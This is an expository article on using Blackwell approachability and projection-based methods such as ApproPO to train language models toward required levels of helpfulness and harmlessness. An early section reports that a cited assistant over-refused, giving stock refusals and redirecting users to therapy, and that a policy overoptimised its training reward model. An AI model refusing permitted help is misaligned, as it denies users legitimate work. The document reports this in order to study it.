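# Blackwell approachability for aligning language models to several objectives with a required target set

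## Aligning one model to several objectives

Blackwell approachability is an idea from game theory about players whose payoffs are vectors, or lists of numbers. In 1956 the mathematician David Blackwell worked out when such a player can drive the average payoff into a chosen set, and gave a rule for doing it. Since 2025 researchers have used that rule to train and steer language models that must do acceptably well on several objectives at once, where each objective is a quality on which people score a model's responses.

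The standard case is a chat assistant that has to be both helpful and harmless. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built one at Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and collected judgements of the two qualities separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks and picked the more helpful of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful response. The first batch had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A scoring model trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. If the two qualities were unrelated, it would have scored roughly at chance, so in this data the response that wins on one objective tends to lose on the other.

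The conflict also showed up in the assistant, whose early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think they had over-trained harmlessness and under-trained helpfulness, since a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score well on a harmful prompt, and refusing is easier to learn than helping. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which amounts to adjusting the balance by hand.

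Using a larger model helps somewhat. When the weight on the harmlessness data was multiplied by ten, the smallest scoring model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest lost 1.5%. But these models only score responses, and scoring both qualities well does not determine how much of each the assistant should deliver.

### Learning from comparisons

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out in three stages. First, a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good example responses. This gives the reference policy. (A policy is the rule by which a model turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses.) Second, people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits a reward model, a network that gives each response $y$ to a prompt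 $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model connects scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

If two responses have equal scores, people are predicted to prefer each one 50% of the time. If the scores differ by 1, people are predicted to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them. The recorded choices therefore can't determine the absolute level of the scores, which is a problem when a target requires a particular score.

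In the third stage the developer trains the policy $\pi$ to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the trained policy's own responses. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the trained policy splits 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.037 points of reward.

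Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Bai and colleagues found evidence that the first concern is real. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one reward model and graded it with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. They still set the penalty's coefficient at only 0.001 and suspected that they could have done without it, so how much the penalty matters in practice varies a lot between projects.

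Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best policy for any reward has the form $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, so one can write the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula gives an ordinary classification loss that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

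With several objectives, the developer can collect comparisons for each objective and fit a separate reward model to each set. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, argue that this also makes the comparisons easier for the people who supply them, since it is easier to judge which of two essays is clearer than which is better overall. The developer must then decide how to use the several scores that each response receives.

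### Scores as points in a plane

Suppose a sensitive prompt has only three possible responses, with invented scores out of ten for helpfulness and harmlessness: a full answer (9, 2), a careful partial answer (6, 7) and a refusal (3, 9). A policy's reward vector lists its average score on each objective. A reference policy that gives each response a third of the time has the reward vector (6, 6). Xiong and Singh also subtract a KL penalty from every entry, but the numbers below omit it because it never exceeds 0.11 here with β = 0.1.

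The reachable set contains every reward vector that some available policy attains. Here a policy can put any probabilities on the three responses, so the reachable set is the filled triangle with corners at (9, 2), (6, 7) and (3, 9). For example, alternating evenly between full and careful answers gives (7.5, 4.5). Nobody can draw this set for a real model, because developers know only the reward vectors of the policies they have trained and scored.

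A reward vector is Pareto optimal when no available policy can raise one objective without lowering another. The reference policy's (6, 6) is not Pareto optimal, since always giving the careful answer scores (6, 7). The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal points, which here form two edges, one from (9, 2) to (6, 7) and one from (6, 7) to (3, 9). Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, because a model that always refuses and a model that answers everything in full both meet it.

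Scalarisation combines the several scores into one number to maximise. Linear scalarisation uses a weighted sum. With equal weights, the full answer scores 5.5, the careful answer 6.5 and the refusal 6, so the careful answer wins. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, they score 6.9, 6.3 and 4.8, so the full answer wins. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists multiplication as another method, which penalises a low score on any one objective. The products here are 18, 42 and 27, so the careful answer wins.

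The remaining definitions concern sets of acceptable reward vectors. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* defines a set as convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The vectors with helpfulness at least 7 and harmlessness at least 5 form a convex set. For example, the set contains (7, 9), (10, 5) and their midpoint (8.5, 7). The vectors that score at least 8 on either objective do not form a convex set, because (8, 0) and (0, 8) both qualify but their midpoint (4, 4) does not.

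The Euclidean distance from a point to a set is the straight-line distance to the nearest point of the set, called the projection. For the convex set just described, a weak model with reward vector (4, 1) has projection (7, 5). The two points differ by 3 in helpfulness and 4 in harmlessness, so the distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. The careful answer's vector (6, 7) has projection (7, 7), at distance 1, because its harmlessness is already high enough and only its helpfulness must increase.

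Convexity matters because it makes the projection unique, as eCampusOntario's *Euclidean projection on a set* notes. With the "at least 8 on one of the two" set, the point (4, 4) has two nearest points, (8, 4) and (4, 8), so a rule of moving toward the nearest acceptable point would not determine which one to move toward.

### Asking for a sum and asking for levels

A developer can make two quite different requests of a training procedure. One is "maximise this weighted sum". The other is "reach at least these levels". Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, put both into a single problem, with weights $w_k$ on some objectives and minimum levels $b_j$ on the others:

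$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k} w_k R_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R_j(x,y)] \ge b_j \ \text{ for each } j$$

Raising $w_k$ gives objective $k$ more importance but doesn't determine the level the model will reach on it, whereas raising $b_j$ raises the level the model must reach on objective $j$.

The three-response example shows how loosely weights control levels. Suppose the developer wants helpfulness of at least 7 and harmlessness of at least 5, and tries to get there by choosing weights. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

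| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.60 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 0.618 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 0.65 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.70 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Only weights between about 0.616 and 0.620 meet both requirements. Without the KL penalty, no such range exists. The careful answer then scores higher than the full answer below 0.625 and lower above it. At exactly 0.625, every mixture of the two ties, so the weighted sum does not favour the one the developer needs. The example exaggerates the difficulty, since a real model spreads its probability over far more than three responses, but the same difficulty arises in practice. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes engineers who set weights, train, look at the behaviour and set the weights again, and calls this a "semi-blind manual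 process". In its example, the operators of a power plant want to double its average output, but doubling the weight on output may not achieve this because outcomes can respond non-linearly to weights.

A weighted sum always has a best policy, but there may be no policy that meets a set of required levels. In the example, no policy attains (8, 6), because the most harmlessness available at a helpfulness of 8 is about 3.7. If a developer imposes both levels as strict constraints, the problem has no solution. Minimizing the distance to the acceptable set instead still produces a policy, but that policy fails the requirement.

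Levels also need a fixed zero, which comparisons do not supply. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score leaves the best policy for a weighted sum unchanged, but it can decide whether a policy passes a harmlessness threshold. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) addressed this by having crowdworkers mark each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, in addition to ranking responses. Training then pushed the harm score, which they call a cost, above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. Xiong and Singh instead assume a known baseline policy whose average reward on each objective equals a fixed constant. That is enough for the mathematics, but a developer learns less from it about what a score of, say, 1.3 means for users.

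A policy can meet a requirement on its average score and still give individual responses that score badly. The policy in the table that meets both requirements gives the full answer, which has a harmlessness score of 2, more than a third of the time. Dai and colleagues first wrote their safety condition as a limit on every response. They then relaxed it to a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the strict version, and added an adjustable margin to control how often harmful responses occur. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises some later methods with stronger requirements, including one that aims for a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. A reward vector is a list of averages, so a method that steers reward vectors into a set has the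 same weakness unless its designer chooses scores that heavily penalise rare bad responses.

For many deployments, required levels still seem more natural to specify than weights. A company can say that its assistant must stay under some rate of harmful replies, but it is much less likely to know that harmlessness deserves a weight of 0.382. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes one way to handle unknown weights, which is to learn a collection of policies that contains a best one for every possible weighting and choose among them later. For a language model, that could mean a great deal of training, most of it spent on trade-offs that nobody will use. A developer who already knows which reward vectors are acceptable would rather train directly toward them, and the projection at least shows which objectives fall short and by how much. The problem is how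 to train a policy toward a required set of reward vectors when nobody knows the right weights in advance.

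## Blackwell's theorem of 1956 and the projection rule

In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, Blackwell (1956) solved a harder version of this problem, in which an opponent also influences the scores.

Two players play the same game again and again. In each round the player chooses an action $i$ while the opponent chooses an action $j$, and the player receives a vector $r(i,j)$ with one entry per objective. Both may randomise. A mixture is a probability distribution over actions, and $r(x,j)$ is the player's expected payoff from mixture $x$ when the opponent plays $j$. After each round the player learns what the opponent did. Adding up the payoffs from the first $T$ rounds and dividing by $T$ gives the player's average payoff:

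$$\bar r_T = \frac{r(x_1, j_1) + r(x_2, j_2) + \dots + r(x_T, j_T)}{T}$$

A set $S$ is approachable if the player has a strategy that makes the distance from $\bar r_T$ to $S$ go to zero whatever the opponent does. Shimkin (2018) notes in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* that averaging expected payoffs instead of realized payoffs makes the results simpler to state and changes the average by only $O(1/\sqrt{T})$.

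### Why one good mixture is not enough

John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers the case where payoffs are single numbers. If every opponent mixture has a reply that earns at least $c$ on average, then some single mixture earns at least $c$ on average against all of them. In matching pennies, for example, two people each show heads or tails, and the player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. A player who knew the opponent's mixture could always earn at least 0 on average. The player can secure the same average without knowing it by showing heads with probability 1/2.

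This fails for vectors. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives a small example. The player picks $x$ and the opponent picks $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff vector is $(x,y)$. The target set contains the vectors whose two entries are equal. A player who knows $y$ can hit the target by choosing $x = y$, but no single $x$ works against every $y$.

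In a repeated game, the player can approach the target on average by copying the opponent's previous number in each round. After $T$ rounds, the difference between the player's sum and the opponent's sum is the player's first number minus the opponent's last, which is at most 1 in size. Their averages therefore differ by at most $1/T$, which is 0.01 after 100 rounds, even if the opponent alternates between 0 and 1 and the player misses the target in every round.

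Copying depends on seeing the opponent's moves, and playing many rounds doesn't help a player who learns nothing about them. In *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, a paper from a doctoral thesis that Blackwell supervised, Katz proved that such a player can approach a closed set only if one fixed mixture keeps the expected payoff inside the set against every opponent.

### The theorem in two forms

Blackwell's theorem gives an exact answer when $S$ is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex. The set is approachable if and only if either of these equivalent conditions holds:

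- **Half-space condition.** For every half-space that contains $S$, the player has a mixture whose expected payoff lies in that half-space whatever the opponent does.
- **Response condition.** For every opponent mixture $y$, the player has a mixture $x$ with $r(x,y)$ in $S$.

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, or the set of vectors $z$ with $u \cdot z \ge c$, where $u$ is a list of weights and $c$ is a threshold. Forcing the payoff into a half-space means guaranteeing a weighted sum of at least $c$, which is a problem about one number. *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues (2021)* notes that the half-space case is equivalent to the classical minimax theorem.

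Abernethy and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose first that every opponent mixture has a reply with payoff in $S$, and take any half-space $u \cdot z \ge c$ containing $S$. Each such reply gives a weighted sum of at least $c$. By the minimax theorem, some single mixture then gives at least $c$ against every opponent mixture, so the player can force the half-space. Conversely, suppose that some opponent mixture $y_0$ has no reply with payoff in $S$. The player's possible payoffs against $y_0$ form a convex set that does not intersect $S$, so a hyperplane separates the two sets. The player cannot force the half-space containing $S$, because the opponent can always play $y_0$.

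The response condition is necessary because an opponent who plays $y_0$ in every round keeps the average payoff at least a fixed distance from $S$. That the condition is also sufficient is more surprising, because the player must act in each round without seeing the opponent's mixture.

The response condition is usually easier to check, while the half-space condition leads directly to a strategy. If the target is not convex, the response condition may not be enough to make it approachable. Suppose each side chooses 0 or 1 and the payoff vector lists the player's choice, then the opponent's. Let the target contain the vectors with first entry 0 and second entry at most ½, together with those with first entry 1 and second entry at least ½. A player who knows the opponent's mixture always has a reply whose expected payoff is in this set. But the opponent can play 0 for a long time, which forces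 the player to bring the average of the first entry close to 0, and then play 1 for twice as long. The average of the second entry is then about ⅔ and that of the first is at most about ⅔, so the average payoff is at least about ⅙ away from the target. The opponent can repeat this over longer and longer stretches, so the distance does not converge to zero.

Blackwell also gave a sufficient condition for approaching a closed set of any shape. Perchet's *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) states it as follows: the set is approachable if, for every point outside it, the player can force the payoff beyond the hyperplane through one of the nearest points of the set. For a general closed set, this condition is not always necessary.

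### The projection rule

After round $t$ the player does the following:

1. Compute the average payoff so far, $\bar r_t$.
2. Find its projection $p_t$ onto $S$. If the average is already in $S$, play anything.
3. Compute the projection direction, $u_t = (p_t - \bar r_t)/\lVert p_t - \bar r_t\rVert$, which is the unit vector from the average to its projection.
4. Play a mixture $x_{t+1}$ with $u_t \cdot r(x_{t+1}, j) \ge u_t \cdot p_t$ for every opponent action $j$.

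The vectors $z$ with $u_t \cdot z = u_t \cdot p_t$ form the hyperplane through the projection $p_t$ perpendicular to $u_t$. The average lies on one side and, because $S$ is convex, all of $S$ lies on the other side or on the hyperplane. The half-space condition guarantees that the mixture in step 4 exists. Shimkin notes that the player can find one by solving the ordinary game whose payoff is the weighted sum $u_t \cdot r$.

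With the earlier target of helpfulness at least 7 and harmlessness at least 5, the average (4, 1) has the projection (7, 5), so the projection direction is (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum at the projection is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 8.2, so the next payoff must have a weighted sum of at least 8.2. A payoff of (9, 3.5) meets this condition even though its harmlessness is below 5, so a single round's payoff can satisfy the rule without being in the target set.

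These weights can also be found by comparing shortfalls. For any unit vector of weights, the shortfall is the lowest weighted sum anywhere in $S$ minus the weighted sum of the average payoff. For the average (4, 1), the shortfall is 3 with all the weight on helpfulness and 4 with all of it on harmlessness. With weights (0.6, 0.8) it is 8.2 − 3.2 = 5, which equals the distance to the set. Shimkin uses the general result that the distance to a convex set equals the largest shortfall over all unit weight vectors, which occurs in the projection direction. So in each round the player works on the combination of objectives that is currently furthest behind.

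### How fast the average approaches the set

The proof follows the squared distance from one round to the next. Write $d_t$ for the distance from $\bar r_t$ to $S$, and $r_{t+1}$ for the next payoff. The new average is $(t\,\bar r_t + r_{t+1})/(t+1)$. Its distance to $S$ is at most its distance to the old projection $p_t$, since $p_t$ belongs to $S$. Expanding the square gives

$$(t+1)^2 d_{t+1}^2 \;\le\; t^2 d_t^2 \;+\; 2t\,(\bar r_t - p_t)\cdot(r_{t+1} - p_t) \;+\; \lVert r_{t+1} - p_t\rVert^2$$

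The middle term is the only place where the player's choice enters the argument. The vector $\bar r_t - p_t$ points away from the set, and step 4 keeps $r_{t+1}$ on the other side of the hyperplane, so the middle term is zero or negative. The last term is at most $D^2$, where $D$ is the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of $S$. The quantity $t^2 d_t^2$ therefore grows by at most $D^2$ per round, so after $T$ rounds $T^2 d_T^2 \le T D^2$, and

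$$d_T \le \frac{D}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Shimkin attributes this bound to Blackwell's own proof. If $D$ is 5, the average is within 0.5 of the set after 100 rounds and within 0.05 after 10,000. Halving the guaranteed distance takes four times as many rounds, which requires little computation in a game but a lot if each round involves training a model.

Suppose the player can carry out step 4 only approximately, so that each payoff may miss the required weighted sum by up to $\varepsilon$. The middle term of the expansion is then at most $2t\,d_t\,\varepsilon$, and induction on $t$ gives $d_T \le \varepsilon + D/\sqrt{T}$, where the $\varepsilon$ term stays the same however many rounds are played.

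Shimkin shows that the distance falls faster, at the rate $(\log T)/T$, if $S$ is bounded and has a smooth boundary, like a ball. This excludes sets with corners, such as those defined by minimum levels like "at least 7 and at least 5". The faster rate also applies only to expected payoffs. When the player draws actions at random, this randomness generally brings the rate for realised payoffs back to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

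### Matching pennies without regret

In matching pennies, showing heads half the time guarantees an average payoff of 0, but it earns only 0 even against an opponent who always shows heads. A player might instead want to do as well as the best fixed action would have done against the opponent's actual moves. This goal can be written as a target set for vector payoffs.

An action's regret in a round is what the action would have earned minus what the player earned. If the player shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent shows heads, the player's expected payoff is $2p-1$. Heads would have earned 1 and tails −1, so the regret vector, with heads first, is $(2(1-p),\, -2p)$. If the opponent shows tails, the signs reverse and the vector is $(-2(1-p),\, 2p)$. The target set contains the vectors with no positive entry.

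No fixed $p$ meets this target against every opponent. If $p$ is below 1, an opponent who shows heads makes the first entry positive, and if $p$ is 1, an opponent who shows tails makes the second entry positive. But the response condition holds, because always showing heads leaves no positive regret against a known opponent who shows heads at least half the time, and always showing tails leaves none against any other known opponent. The target is therefore approachable by Blackwell's theorem.

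The projection rule takes a simple form here. A lecture note from Columbia University explains that the difference between the average regret vector and its projection is the average with every negative entry replaced by zero. Li, Peng and Zhu (2020), in *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, show that step 4 then amounts to playing each action with probability proportional to its positive average regret, a strategy called regret matching. Suppose the player starts with $p = 0.5$ and the opponent shows heads twice and then tails four times:

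| Round | Probability of heads | Opponent shows | Regret this round | Average regret | Distance to target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | heads | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | heads | (0, −2) | (0.5, −1.5) | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | tails | (0, 2) | (0.33, −0.33) | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | tails | (0, 2) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.5 | tails | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0 | tails | (−2, 0) | (−0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 |

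The distance rises in rounds 4 and 5 because the player keeps showing heads for a while after the opponent has switched. This is consistent with the proof, which limits how fast $t^2 d_t^2$ can grow but does not require the distance to fall every round. No regret vector is longer than 2, so for this target the expansion bounds the distance by $2/\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 rounds, neither action's average regret can exceed 0.02. If the opponent shows heads in 70% of those rounds, always showing heads would have earned 0.4 per round, so the player must have earned at least 0.38 per round.

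### The equivalence with no-regret learning

A strategy has no regret if its average regret shrinks to zero against any sequence of opponent moves. James Hannan published the first such strategy in 1956, and Blackwell pointed out that approachability yields essentially the same guarantee, much as in the pennies example. Abernethy and colleagues showed that the two are equivalent in the sense that any approachability algorithm can be converted into a no-regret algorithm, and vice versa. Many researchers had believed for decades that approachability was the stronger tool.

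Their version of no-regret learning is online linear optimisation. In each round, a learner picks a point from a bounded convex set and then sees a list of weights, one per coordinate. The learner's loss is the weighted sum of the point's coordinates, and regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from playing the best single point in every round.

An approachability strategy can use such a learner to choose the weights on the objectives. Abernethy and colleagues do this for cones and extend it to other convex sets by adding a dimension. Shimkin found a more direct argument that uses shortfalls. Before each round, the learner picks weights to make the shortfall large. The player then plays a mixture that meets the set's requirement for those weights, so the shortfall under them is never positive. Because the learner has no regret, the average shortfall under its chosen weights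 is almost as large as under the best fixed weights, where it equals the distance from the average payoff to $S$. The distance is therefore at most the regret divided by $T$.

Blackwell's rule corresponds to a learner who always picks the weights that would have worked best over all earlier rounds. This strategy, called follow the leader, is bad in general. Shimkin gives a sequence of payoffs on which the best weights change every round and regret grows in proportion to $T$. Blackwell's rule still works because shortening the weight vector does not change which mixtures meet the requirement. A learner who adds a penalty on large weights therefore produces the same play, and that learner's regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$.

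The equivalence allows a wider choice of algorithms. Online gradient descent, for example, changes the weights a little after each round instead of recomputing the projection. Shimkin's bound for it is $4\sqrt{2}\,D/\sqrt{T}$, which has the same rate as Blackwell's but a worse constant. Abernethy and colleagues used the equivalence to build an efficient method for calibrated forecasting, which requires that it rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, even if an adversary chooses the weather.

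However, the conversion can make the original problem look harder than it is. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) constructs games in which the player can keep the average payoff exactly inside the target, but the converted no-regret problem has regret that no algorithm can avoid. The paper also proves that a tight conversion exists for a broader kind of regret, which compares the player's actions with transformed versions of them that may lie outside the set of allowed actions.

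Measuring straight-line distance worsens the regret bound. With $K$ actions, the standard approachability argument gives total regret of order $\sqrt{TK}$, whereas the best possible order is $\sqrt{T\log K}$. For 100 actions, the first is nearly five times the second, ignoring constants. Measuring distance by the largest entry recovers the better rate in many problems. The difference is small with two or three objectives, so this is a weak reason to avoid Blackwell's rule when the objectives are just helpfulness and harmlessness.

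*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent (2026)* shows that approachability is equivalent to gradient equilibrium, another goal in online learning. A learner reaches gradient equilibrium when the gradients of the losses, taken at the learner's choices, average out to zero. For forecasts scored by squared error, this means they are neither too high nor too low on average. This guarantee differs from low regret, so the equivalence extends Blackwell's theorem beyond comparisons with the best fixed action.

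### The rule without an opponent

A developer who trains a model on fixed reward models has no opponent. The developer picks a vector $v$ from the reachable set, so the response condition requires only that the reachable set and the target set share a point. The theorem is then trivial, because a developer who knew such a point could choose it every time. The projection rule is still useful because the developer does not know where the shared point is.

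Without an opponent, the projection rule becomes the Frank-Wolfe method, a procedure for minimising a smooth convex function over a convex set. The argument here is a direct calculation from the rule, not a theorem taken from Blackwell or the later authors. Let $f(z)$ be half the squared distance from $z$ to $S$. Its gradient at the current average is $\bar r_t - p_t$, which points exactly opposite to the projection direction. The Frank-Wolfe method repeatedly replaces the function by its linear approximation, minimises that approximation over the allowed set, and moves part of the way toward the minimiser. For this $f$ the steps are

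$$v_{t+1} = \arg\max_{v}\; u_t \cdot v, \qquad \bar r_{t+1} = \bar r_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,(v_{t+1} - \bar r_t)$$

where $v$ ranges over the reachable set. The second formula is just the update of a running average. Blackwell's rule would accept any $v$ beyond the hyperplane, and the Frank-Wolfe method takes the one furthest beyond it. If the target is reachable, the furthest one always qualifies, so the bound $D/\sqrt{T}$ still holds.

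The three-response example shows the method at work. The full answer scores (9, 2), the careful answer (6, 7) and the refusal (3, 9), and the target is again at least 7 and at least 5. Start from the reference policy at (6, 6) and leave out the KL penalty:

| Round | Projection direction used | Policy chosen | Average so far | Distance to target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | reference | (6, 6) | 1.00 |
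| 2 | (1, 0) | full answer | (7.5, 4) | 1.00 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | refusal | (6, 5.67) | 1.00 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | full answer | (6.75, 4.75) | 0.35 |
| 5 | (0.71, 0.71) | careful answer | (6.6, 5.2) | 0.40 |
| 6 | (1, 0) | full answer | (7, 4.67) | 0.33 |

When no fixed weights reach the target set, the projection rule gets close to it by changing the weights between rounds and averaging the results. Each round only requires maximising a weighted sum, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do, so the rule became attractive for learned policies and later for language models.

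The guarantee applies only to the average reward vector, though. The policy from round 6, for example, always gives the full answer and has a harmlessness score of 2. To obtain the average, the developer has to deploy a mixture policy, which picks one of the six policies at random to answer each prompt.

The Frank-Wolfe reading also covers targets that no policy can reach, where Blackwell's theorem says only that the set is not approachable. The method still minimises the distance over the reachable set. If $M$ is the largest distance between two reachable vectors and $d_*$ is the smallest possible distance to the target, the standard analysis gives

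$$d_T^2 - d_*^2 \;\le\; \frac{M^2\,(1+\ln T)}{T}$$

If the developer asks for helpfulness of at least 8 and harmlessness of at least 6, the average converges to about (6.97, 5.38). This point is 1.20 from the target, the closest any policy can come. The projection direction converges to weights of 0.625 on helpfulness and 0.375 on harmlessness, at which the full answer and the careful answer have the same weighted score.

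## From repeated games to learned policies, 2004 to 2021

In Blackwell's game, each action brings its payoff immediately and the next round starts afresh. When a controller runs a robot or a heating system, each action also changes the state it faces next, so an action that scores badly now can lead to better scores later. The projection rule still works if one round consists of choosing a policy, running it for a while and recording its reward vector.

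Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, did this for systems that the player has to learn about and that an opponent may interfere with. They illustrate this with a temperature controller whose cooler always takes the temperature below the desired range and whose heater always takes it above. The controller can still keep the average temperature in the range by cooling whenever the average so far is too high and heating whenever it is too low. If the target also covers humidity, the average can be off target in any direction of the plane, and each direction may need a different policy.

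Their first algorithm lays a grid over the possible directions and trains a separate learner for each one. The second works on one direction at a time and keeps it fixed long enough for learning to succeed. Both get as close as required to any target that the projection rule could approach with full knowledge of the system. Both also assume that the system keeps returning to some reference state whatever the players do, which excludes systems where mistakes can have permanent consequences. The first algorithm needs many learners. At a grid spacing of 10 degrees, it trains 36 for two objectives and about 400 for three.

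### ApproPO: a learner for the weights and a learner for the policy

*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) avoided the grid by using an online learning algorithm to choose the weights. Its method, approachability-based policy optimisation (ApproPO), has no outside opponent. The environment produces a list of measurements at every step, such as distance travelled or whether the agent hit a rock. A policy's reward vector $v(\pi)$ is the expected sum of these measurements over an episode, with later steps given less weight by a discount factor γ below 1. The task is to bring the reward vector into a convex target set $S$, or as close to it as possible.

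The method is easiest to describe when $S$ is a convex cone, which means that adding two of its members, or multiplying one by a non-negative number, gives another member. The vectors with no negative entry form a cone. A list of minimum levels becomes this cone if the developer first subtracts the required levels from the scores. For a cone, the distance from a policy's reward vector to the target is

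$$\mathrm{dist}(v(\pi), S) = \max_{w \in W}\; -\,w \cdot v(\pi)$$

where $W$ contains the weight vectors of length at most 1 that give every member of $S$ a weighted sum of at least zero. (Miryoosefi and colleagues write the weights with the opposite sign.) Minimising the distance is therefore a two-player game in which one player picks weights to expose the largest shortfall and the other picks a policy to reduce it. Each round has four steps:

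1. The online learner proposes weights $w_t$.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy $\pi_t$ to maximise the single reward $w_t \cdot z$, where $z$ is the list of measurements at each step.
3. The developer runs $\pi_t$ several times and averages the results to get an estimate $\hat v_t$ of its reward vector.
4. The online learner changes the weights to $w_t - \eta\,\hat v_t$, where η is a step size, and moves to the nearest point of $W$ if this takes it outside.

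Step 4 is online gradient descent. When the target set requires a minimum level for each objective, this step raises the weight on any objective that fell short in the latest round and lowers the weight on any that exceeded its level.

If the target is helpfulness of at least 7 and harmlessness of at least 5, subtracting these levels from the scores of the three earlier responses gives (2, −3) for the full answer, (−1, 2) for the careful answer and (−4, 4) for the refusal. The weights start at (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.05, chosen for illustration. The careful answer has the highest weighted sum in the first round, so the weights move to (0.55, 0.40). It has the highest sum again in the second round, and the weights move to (0.60, 0.30). In the third round, the full answer has the highest sum. The average original score over the three rounds is (7, 5.33), which is in the target set,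 so the developer can stop.

### Why the result is a mixture policy

After $T$ rounds, ApproPO returns a mixture policy that chooses each of the $T$ trained policies with equal probability. In the example, the mixture gives the careful answer two thirds of the time and the full answer one third of the time. As with Blackwell's rule, the guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the last policy trained.

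The agent must draw one policy before an episode starts and follow it to the end. Suppose one policy steers a rover to the left of a rock and another steers it to the right. Either policy is safe if followed to the end, but drawing again at every step could send the rover into the rock, because it would reach states that neither policy visits on its own.

If no measurement vector is longer than $B$ and the target is a cone, the mixture $\bar\mu$ satisfies

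$$\mathrm{dist}(v(\bar\mu), S) \;\le\; \min_{\mu}\,\mathrm{dist}(v(\mu), S) \;+\; \Big(\frac{B}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon_1\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt T} \;+\; \varepsilon_0 + 2\varepsilon_1$$

The first term is the smallest distance any mixture can achieve, which is zero for a reachable target. The second comes from the online learner's regret and shrinks at Blackwell's rate. The other two, like the error term in the bound for Blackwell's rule, do not shrink with more rounds. Of these, $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest gap between a trained policy's weighted reward and the best available, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest error in estimating a reward vector.

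With $B = 1$ and γ = 0.99, the middle term is about 1 after 10,000 rounds. That may be acceptable for a sum that can reach 100, but it is too large to be useful for a probability that must stay below 0.2.

For a bounded convex target that is not a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues append a constant entry κ to every vector and use the cone generated by the extended target set. This multiplies the bound by $1+\delta$. A larger κ allows a smaller δ but also increases $B$ in the middle term, which makes the guaranteed convergence slower. If the longest vector in the target has length 10, keeping δ at 0.02 requires κ = 50.

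### Reducing the amount of training

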